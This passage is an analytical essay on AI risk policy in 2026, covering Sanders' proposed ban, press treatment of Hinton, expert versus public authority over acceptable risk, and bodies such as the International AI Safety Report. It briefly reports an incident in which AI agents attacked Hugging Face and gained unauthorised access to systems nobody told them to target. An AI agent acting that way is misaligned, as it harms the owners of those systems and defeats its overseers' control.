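In early December Sanders called AI a national emergency and promised to bring his bill back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Associated Press reported that a new group called Irreplaceable had started a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, but lawmakers hadn't agreed on the main content of a law or on whether it should override state laws.

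### Did the warnings or the incidents cause the response?

Governments and companies may have acted in 2026 because of scientists' warnings or because of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed only a week before the staff letter. One way to compare these explanations is to look at the reasons people gave.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Amodei asks for mandatory testing of advanced models | Speed of AI progress and its risks |
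| 27 July | Nvidia forms a coalition to develop AI safety and security tools | The attack on Hugging Face, according to CNA |
| 28 July | Company staff ask for tools to pace AI | Automated AI research and competitive pressure |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | AI speeding up AI research, and the attack |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar propose a ban | AI leaders' own fears of losing control |
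| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | More time for security and alignment |

Some people in Congress and the industry wanted stronger government powers before the attack became public. Amodei's June proposal, described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), included compulsory tests for loss of control and automated research. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill the same month that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model posing "an imminent catastrophic risk".

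The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), doesn't mention the attack. Before staff published the letter, Bloomberg reported that they were circulating it, and they may have started planning it before OpenAI's disclosure. The attack could still have persuaded people to sign.

Amodei gives the clearest evidence that incidents mattered. He says he changed his mind after watching AI speed up research at his own and other companies, and then seeing the incident in which agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. So by his account, the scientists who signed the pause letter didn't persuade him. But he heads a company and is explaining its change of policy, so this may not be the whole story.

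His argument about 2023 is also incomplete. A pause then might have taught researchers little about today's models, but governments could have spent the next three years developing the tools for pacing AI that company staff said in July were still missing.

Sanders relied more on testimony. In September he said it would be irresponsible to let AI leaders continue if they admitted they were losing control. In December he told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say people can't control the technology. But the bill also seems to have been written with incidents in mind. Crowell & Moring lists unauthorised access to secure systems among the bill's criteria for superintelligence, and OpenAI's agents had already gained such access in July.

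Incidents explain several narrower bills better than the warnings do. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack someone. Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would set security standards for organisations that use agents. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects Congress to focus on cybersecurity because of the recent breaches.

Warnings and incidents are also hard to separate because people use one to interpret the other. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Huang saw it as an engineering failure that better isolation would have prevented, while Hinton called it a "little Chernobyl". A senator who had never heard a warning about losing control of AI would have had less reason to prefer Hinton's reading. Senators were due to hear from both Hinton and an investigator of the attack at the September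 briefing.

The political scientist John Kingdon found that a crisis seldom puts a problem at the top of a government's agenda by itself, and is more likely to do so if people already believe there is a problem. American drug law is an example. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but his bill stalled until 1962, when people learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects and began to care about the issue. Kefauver's bill was ready, and Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, although the trouble with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

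Something similar probably happened with AI in 2026. Warnings and proposals came first, and the attack made them more urgent. The order of events fits this account, but other developments could also have prompted the response. AI improved rapidly that year, researchers resigned in public, and an election approached while voters were worried about jobs and power bills. It is hard to separate the effects of the attack and the warnings from the rest, because nobody can observe the same year without one or the other.

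In 2023, before AI agents had attacked anyone, governments held a summit, founded institutes and issued an executive order. So governments don't need an incident before they respond with meetings and modest rules. But millions of people had just seen what AI could do through ChatGPT, so warnings alone may not explain that response. So far, warnings and incidents together haven't produced a binding federal limit on advanced AI.

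### How the press presents the people who warn

Reporters often introduce Hinton as the "godfather of AI". NDTV Profit used the label in an English headline about his September briefing, Fourlis (2026) used it in a Greek one in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, and the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika used it in a Bengali one. The label fairly credits him with helping to invent the methods behind today's systems, but it also suggests authority well beyond neural networks.

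Prestige makes a message more persuasive, at least at first. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, they credited an article on atomic submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, about 23% of students moved towards the article's view when the source was trustworthy, compared with about 7% when it wasn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. If calling a scientist a "godfather" of AI works the same way, it may affect readers' first reactions more than their lasting opinions.

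Estimates of the probability of extinction attract even more press attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X, and that the reaction became much stronger when Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10%. Axios explained that such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty within an AI company. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety say that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

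Both interpretations are reasonable, but a single number hides how much experts disagree. Reporters could give a range instead without losing much trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020, partly with readers of the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a figure made people see it as more uncertain but reduced their trust only slightly. But the study used figures such as unemployment rates, which are much better founded than anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

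Headlines can also misstate what people giving a warning asked for. In an open letter, AI company employees asked the government to help create the means to slow AI development later. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, said they had urged the government to slow it. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, complained that opponents ignored this distinction. The headline made the letter sound bolder and easier to dismiss, since someone who opposes slowing AI now could still want the option.

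Reporters also tend to pair someone who warns with someone who disagrees. The May 2023 story followed Hinton's fears with the views of Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Gomez called some of the fears "detached from the reality" of what models could do. The story also disclosed that Hinton had invested in Gomez's company, Cohere.

Quoting both sides can mislead readers when experts mostly agree. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans contribute to warming and that natural changes alone explain it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first view by then. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side of an issue. Those who also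 read a comment from each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts agreed from issues that divided them.

AI researchers disagree about extinction, so quoting both sides isn't false balance in the same way. The bigger problem is that reporters tend to choose people with strong opinions. A reader who sees Huang's 0% next to Hinton's 10% to 20% learns that the two men disagree, but not what a typical AI researcher thinks.

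### Margaret Mitchell's complaint

The press also chooses whom to quote. Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell quoted earlier) once helped lead Google's AI ethics team. In May 2023 she said she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade at Google, especially after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. Google later forced out Mitchell too. She called it a "privilege" for Hinton to skip over discrimination and hate speech already hurting people and worry about something further off.

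Gebru had co-written a paper arguing that large language models absorb prejudice from their training data, use a lot of energy and mislead people with fluent text. Google managers wanted her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. When she left, Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. The 2023 pause letter cited the paper as part of its evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors objected that the letter ignored the harms they had written about.

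When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru that May, he said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as AI taking over. He later told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but he still thought smarter-than-human AI was the greater threat.

His reply explains his priorities but doesn't answer the complaint. Someone can believe that extinction would be worse than discrimination and still defend a colleague who loses her job for describing discrimination. If speaking is easier after leaving, those who speak while still employed deserve more credit. Gebru risked more than Hinton, and her warnings were easier to check because they concerned systems that already existed.

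The reason the press and politicians listened more to Hinton is less clear. Gebru is a Black woman and was much less famous, and either fact could have reduced her audience. But Hinton also made a more dramatic claim just after ChatGPT had become famous, while Gebru lost her job two years before most people had used a language model. Hinton knows what it is like for colleagues to dismiss a field. Ajker Patrika reports that in 2009 a reviewer told Hinton's friend Bengio that a paper on neural networks had no place at a machine learning conference.

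In 2026, none of the three speakers announced for the Senate briefing was known mainly for work on discrimination or other present harms. But the White House had raised such harms with Congress in March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face, when it asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down and respect intellectual property, among other aims. The Associated Press summary of that request doesn't mention losing control of AI.

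## Should an expert's warning count for more than public concern?

Experts' judgment should count for more than public concern on how likely an AI disaster is. But the people who would bear the risk should have the final word on whether it is worth taking and who may impose it. This division is imperfect, because experts' values affect what they report, and ordinary people sometimes know facts that experts miss. It is still useful, because people often argue about how much risk is acceptable as if they were arguing about how likely the harm is.

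### Knowing the risk and accepting it

A doctor knows far better than a patient how likely smoking is to cause lung cancer, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to decide whether the patient smokes. When the smoke reaches other people, the smoker's willingness to take the risk doesn't entitle the smoker to decide alone either, so legislators decide where people may smoke.

Building advanced AI exposes other people to risk, like smoking in a shared room. Amodei said in 2025 that there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios. Both run companies that build advanced AI. They may believe that their rivals would do it less carefully, but by continuing they accept the risk on behalf of eight billion people, hardly any of whom had a say. Their knowledge of AI makes their estimates worth hearing, but it doesn't give them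 the authority to accept the risk for everyone else.

Better evidence wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. In *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, M. Anthony Mills (2023) points out that although people often say policy should follow the science, in a representative democracy it also responds to popular opinion and other pressures. If researchers somehow proved that the risk of extinction was 3%, voters would still have to decide whether that was too high.

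### Whom to believe about the probability

Most people can't check claims about AI research, so they have to rely on someone else to judge probabilities. Goldman's five tests help them choose whom to rely on. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that a policy can be democratic even if citizens can't assess the science behind it, provided that they can reliably tell which experts to trust and what those experts agree on.

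She suggests that they check four things:

- **Expertise.** Active researchers in the field rank above scientists from other fields, and researchers whose work changed the field rank highest.
- **Honesty.** Warning signs include a financial stake in the conclusion and a history of misleading statements.
- **Responsibility.** A trustworthy expert answers objections. One who repeats the same claim after someone has refuted it is not worth following, and a layperson can often spot this without knowing the subject.
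- **Consensus.** If the great majority of trustworthy and diverse experts agree, laypeople should accept their conclusion despite a few dissenters. Before that, they should suspend judgment.

Hinton and Bengio rank at the very top on expertise, at least about neural networks. The consensus test is much harder for them to pass. Anderson applied her criteria to global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily use them. That is optimistic even for climate science, since reading a literature survey takes practice, but readers will at least find the same conclusion in statements from many national academies. A reader who looks up the risk of human extinction from AI will find estimates from under 1% to over 50%.

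By Anderson's rule, laypeople should suspend judgment about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which is different from believing that it won't. The rule doesn't tell a government what to do, because a government that waits for a consensus is choosing to accept the risk in the meantime.

### What the public counts besides deaths

People can know that a technology kills few people and still consider it very risky. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon put nuclear power first, while a group of experts in risk assessment put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each year. Yet the League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of anything on the list, so their ranking can't be dismissed as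 ignorance of the numbers, as experts sometimes dismiss public fear.

Slovic found that people see a risk as greater when it is new, when it could kill many people at once, when they didn't choose it or can't control it, and when some people get the benefits while others bear the danger. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, estimated in 1969 that the public accepts roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities people choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them.

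Superintelligence has nearly all of these features. Slovic's work therefore suggests that it would alarm people even if experts thought a disaster unlikely, and that part of the alarm would be reasonable. Someone who objects to a risk because nobody asked for their consent may still have judged its probability correctly.

Other parts of public fear are mistakes. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in a review of Slovic's work that people often fixate on a frightening outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the next year. Slovic's later research found that people who like a technology tend to think it both safer and more useful, although a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Public dread is therefore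 a good reason to ask whether people have consented to a risk, but a poor reason to raise one's estimate of its probability.

Ordinary people can also be right about the facts when experts are wrong. In the early 1980s, British government advisers judged the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe if workers used it as directed. Farm workers replied that nobody on a real farm could always do so. They often lacked the proper clothing, and an employee could hardly refuse to spray because the wind had changed. The sociologist Brian Wynne used the case to show that the experts had relied on an assumption about working life, a subject the workers knew better. An AI company that tests a model under controlled conditions makes similar assumptions. An office worker who has given an AI agent all her passwords to save time knows something about the risk that the company's researchers may not.

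Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, thinks that experts often start from too narrow a question and that the public should help decide what they study. In a 2003 essay, she recommended asking what a technology is for, who could get hurt, who benefits and how anyone would know. Even an accurate forecast of the probability of extinction doesn't answer any of these questions.

### How values get into experts' claims

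The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner pointed out that people rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" means the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

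Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide. That is good advice for AI researchers, since someone who says "10%" leaves more to the public than someone who says "AI will kill us". But Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report 10%, a researcher must first decide that the evidence is good enough to say 10% rather than 1%.

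Scientists also make judgments like this long before they write a conclusion. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science at Michigan State University, uses the example of research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours raises the risk of needless regulation, and leaving them out raises the risk of missing a danger. Someone reviewing an AI agent's odd behaviour faces the same choice when deciding whether to record it as an escape attempt or a bug.

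In Douglas's view, values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not take the place of evidence. A researcher may say that the evidence is thin but the danger is too great to keep quiet about, but may not put the risk at 10% because 1% wouldn't get into the news. Hinton comes uncomfortably close to breaking this rule when he says that the point of giving numbers is to show that the risk is serious. But he openly calls his own figure a guess, so he is hardly presenting it as a measurement.

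Inductive risk explains part of Hinton's disagreement with Huang. Huang is worried about the harm a false alarm would do. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he said that "scaring people is unnecessary" and irresponsible, and Scribner reports that he also called predictions of doom "hurtful". Hinton, who is worried about missing a real threat, argues that even a relatively small chance of extinction deserves serious attention because nobody could undo it, according to Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

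A false alarm could delay useful medicines or frighten people needlessly, while failing to warn of a real danger could lead to human extinction. The two men could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to speak out. But a dislike of scaring people isn't evidence for Huang's estimate of 0%.

### How the threshold for action moves

A simple calculation shows how facts and values combine. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs 50. The units can stand for money or anything else that people care about, and all the numbers are invented. The precaution pays if the probability of the disaster, multiplied by 50, is more than 1:

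threshold = cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent = 1 / 50 = 2%

With a threshold of 2%, the precaution is worthwhile only if it saves more than 1 unit on average. An expert who puts the risk at 10%, close to the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, expects it to save 5 units and so would favor it. An expert who puts the risk at 0.4%, close to the median among superforecasters, expects it to save only 0.2 units and so would oppose it. Their disagreement about the facts is enough to make them disagree about what to do.

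The next table keeps both probabilities and changes only the value that people put on the loss.

| Value put on the loss | Threshold | Expert at 10% | Expert at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | Don't act | Don't act |
| 50 | 2% | Act | Don't act |
| 500 | 0.2% | Act | Act |

Moving from one row to the next requires no new knowledge about AI. One person might choose 50 because she counts only people alive today, while another chooses 500 because he also counts the generations that would never be born. Experience training neural networks doesn't make anyone better at choosing between these numbers. The cost of the precaution also depends partly on values. If slowing AI would delay treatments for disease, someone who gives great weight to today's patients might put the cost at 10 instead of 1. With a loss of 50, the threshold would then rise to 20%.

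A layperson who follows Anderson's advice and suspends judgment between the two experts still has to choose, and even a neutral way of averaging the two estimates can decide the outcome. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.4% is 5.2%, well above the 2% threshold. But forecasters often prefer a geometric mean for probabilities this far apart, which gives 2%, exactly on the threshold.

Whether a precaution is justified also depends on its cost and effectiveness. Suppose a rule requiring companies to report on automated research costs only 0.01 and has a one in ten chance of preventing the disaster. With a loss of 50, its threshold is 0.01 / (0.1 × 50), or 0.2%, so both experts should support it. A ban that costs 10 and always works has a threshold of 20%, so both should oppose it. Their disagreement about the probability matters only for measures with thresholds between their two estimates. People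 who treat Hinton's 10% as the case for a ban overlook this, as do people who reject his figure to avoid any regulation.

The calculation leaves out fairness. It adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it treats a risk that people have agreed to the same as an equal one that a company has imposed on them. It also ignores who bears the losses. A precaution might do more good than harm overall and still be unfair if poor countries lost the most from slower progress while rich ones felt safer.

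### Hinton's bus

Hinton's best-known argument about acceptable risk is that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. By the calculation above, he is right about the bus. Waiting for the next one takes a few minutes and a crash could kill someone, so the threshold for acceptable risk in this case is far below 10%.

The risk of a crash on an ordinary bus trip is far below 0.4%. Someone who took 500 trips a year at that risk would have an 87% chance of at least one crash. No sensible person would board a bus at either Hinton's or the superforecasters' estimate of the risk. The bus analogy therefore works whichever estimate is right, but only because staying off a bus is so easy.

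Forgoing AI might carry its own risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Patients accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation if they would probably die without it. Bostrom is considering people alive now, all of whom will eventually die unless someone finds a way to prevent ageing. His comparison is much less convincing to anyone who cares as much about later generations, because humanity as a whole isn't dying of old age. Whether AI is more like the bus or the operation depends partly on how much good it would do, which experts can help to estimate, and partly on whose lives people count.

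Both comparisons also involve someone who hears the odds and then chooses. A passenger can stay off the bus and a patient can refuse the operation, but a person who objects to superintelligence can't opt out of living alongside it. The analogy would be closer if the passengers learned about the brakes only after the bus had left with its doors locked. Hinton's version leaves out consent, which is the strongest part of his case.

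Huang told CBS News that existing rules on product liability and unauthorised entry are sufficient. Liability gives bus companies a good reason to check their brakes, and it could give AI companies a similar reason to make sure their agents don't break into other people's networks. It works less well if the damage is worth more than the company, since a bankrupt company can't pay, and it wouldn't work at all if AI killed everyone, since there would be no court to hear the case.

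### When the stakes are enormous

Critics object that under this way of thinking, any frightening story could justify action. If extinction counts as a loss of a billion units, a precaution that sacrifices one unit is worth taking when the risk is above one in a billion. It would then be hard to justify refusing to give money to a stranger who threatened to end the world with magic. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

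The objection is sound against anyone who thinks the size of a possible loss settles the matter by itself. People can invent any number of disasters, and a government that paid to prevent them all would soon run out of money. Precautions can also risk enormous losses. An authority strong enough to police every computer in the world might turn into a permanent dictatorship, and a world without advanced AI might be less able to stop an engineered disease. When taking a precaution and not taking it could both lead to huge losses, the likelihood of each loss matters too, and people need evidence to judge it.

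But most estimates of the risk from AI aren't tiny. Roughly one American home in 400 has a fire in a given year, and nobody thinks homeowners are being fooled when they insure against it. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 covers a longer period and is much less reliable, but it is far higher than one in a billion. Anyone who uses this objection against AI researchers has to argue that the true probability is many thousands of times lower than the sceptical forecasters think.

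### Who should have the final word?

One answer is to let experts decide. This would avoid errors like the extra road deaths of 2001, and complicated rules for AI need people who understand the systems. The usual objection is that this is technocracy, or rule by experts who answer to nobody. *Defusing the Democracy Defense*, a talk about this objection, quotes the American philosopher John Dewey, who warned in 1927 that experts inevitably become "a class with private interests and private knowledge". This is a real concern for AI because many of the best-informed experts own shares in the companies they would be judging. AI researchers are also split almost evenly over whether development should go faster or slower, so a government could not simply do what the experts say.

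Experts have authority in a democracy, but they have to keep earning it. *The Rightful Place of Science*, in a volume on science, values and democracy, ties that authority to scientists' own values and behaviour. Knight Foundation's *“Defactionalizing” Science* quotes an old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top", meaning that they should be available to advise but not be in charge.

Another answer is to let the public decide everything. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the 2023 extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating AI systems that could pose this risk. They noted that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to gain power and wealth from AI, and that the regulations they proposed would strengthen their position. They also argued that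 signers who really believed extinction was close should shut down their data centres, and that if it wasn't close, governments should deal with more urgent harms first.

Lazar and colleagues ask a very good question about a majority, which the AI companies have never answered. Their argument about timing is weaker because, as Chan and colleagues point out, safeguards can take years to put in place. Lazar and colleagues also assumed that runaway AI would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee, which many company researchers no longer believe.

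Critics call putting the public first populism, because a majority can be wrong about the facts and voting doesn't correct the error. Polls on AI are an especially poor basis for policy because the answers depend so much on the wording. Another problem is that a majority of Americans could vote to build superintelligence, but the danger would fall equally on Nigerians and on children too young to vote. If it is wrong for a company to impose a risk on people who had no say, it isn't clearly right for one country's voters to do it.

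A third view is that neither experts nor the public should carry special weight, because only arguments matter. This view appeals to people who dislike hearing Hinton's Nobel Prize used to settle the debate, and it is right for anyone able to check the argument in question. A good economist can judge the equations in the September paper without knowing who wrote them. But most people can't check such arguments, and even specialists rely on each other. The philosopher John Hardwig cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. A reader who rejects all testimony would have to reject most of science. Laypeople also aren't very good at judging arguments without expert help, as AI Impacts found when its readers were impressed by an argument about music production.

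The most defensible answer is to rely on experts to estimate how likely harm is and on the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. This answers the charge of technocracy, because experts don't choose how much risk others should bear, and the charge of populism, because the public doesn't vote on the facts. The strongest objection is that experts' values already affect their estimates, so voters who set policy by those estimates partly adopt the experts' values without knowing it. The farm workers' case poses a different problem, because they had facts that the experts lacked.

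Both problems are reasons for more contact between experts and the public, not for giving either group the whole decision. Experts can give a range instead of a single number, say which harms they counted, and explain which kind of mistake they were trying harder to avoid. The public can tell experts which harms to study and point out assumptions that don't hold in practice. Experts may still be wrong about the probability and voters may still choose badly, but each group will be answering a question on which its opinion should count.

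### Institutions that could combine both

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing to a shared expert opinion. Governments agreed to commission it at the Bletchley summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises the evidence but makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves governments to decide how much risk is acceptable.

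The International AI Safety Report also describes disagreement openly. Its 2025 edition says that some experts find a loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. For someone applying Anderson's test, this is more useful than an open letter because it shows where there is no consensus. The report's "evidence dilemma" is Rudner's problem applied to governments, which may act unnecessarily if they act early and too late if they wait for proof. One weakness is that the report's chairman is among the best-known people giving the warnings, although the panel's wide membership reduces his influence.

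Other scientists want a body that does more than summarise. Constantin reports that on 13 October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and about 400 others called for an international organisation to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, and to keep a record of containment failures. A public record would give experts outside the companies evidence for their estimates. Setting standards, however, requires deciding how often a failure is tolerable, and the scientists have no special claim to make that decision alone.

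Citizens' assemblies could help with that decision. Organisers choose ordinary people at random and give them time to question experts and discuss the subject before making recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024 with 60 members, and a smaller British panel of 11 people followed the events around the Bletchley summit. After several days of discussion, members understand the options, which people answering a telephone poll usually don't.

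So far these panels have been small, and governments have been free to ignore them. The organisers also have a lot of influence because they choose the speakers. The Harvard audience, for example, became more worried after an event with one main speaker. To be fair, an assembly on superintelligence must hear from someone like Hubinger and someone like Narayanan, and then discuss how much risk would be acceptable for which benefits. Asking the members to estimate the probability themselves would be a mistake.

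In Democracy Paradox's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk discusses her proposal for a "science court", in which rival experts argue against each other before a jury of citizens. The idea goes back to Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who in the 1960s wanted scientists to be the judges and to rule only on facts. Pamuk prefers citizens because she thinks scientific findings are always incomplete, even if they are reliable, and experts choose what to leave out. Cross-examination would suit the AI debate, in which well-known opponents mostly answer each other through reporters. But a jury might reward the better speaker, and jurors would face the same difficulty as Goldman's novice.

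Independent auditors can supply facts that neither assemblies nor outside experts can get, as METR did at Anthropic. The public benefits only if auditors are free to publish what they find, and METR was not entirely free to do so. Auditors also need someone to set a limit they can check against.

In 1987, after a long public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector recommended that regulators publish the level of risk they considered tolerable, so that the public could discuss it. The Health and Safety Executive did so the following year. It set the maximum tolerable risk to any member of the public from a large industrial plant at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and treated 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

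The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 per year if spread evenly, and the experts' 3% in the same tournament is about 1 in 2,600. The experts' figure would exceed the British limit. The superforecasters' figure would meet it, but would still be about 50 times the level that regulators consider broadly acceptable. This comparison understates the concern about AI, because the limit covers the danger to one person, and regulators worry more about accidents that could kill many people at once.

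The European Union has taken a different approach to AI, letting companies that sign its 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The companies have to explain these criteria to regulators, which is better than keeping them secret, but they still make the first choice about a risk that other people will bear. According to Common Dreams, Hinton objected to this kind of self-regulation in October, when he asked whether tobacco companies should have been allowed to design the warnings on cigarette packets.
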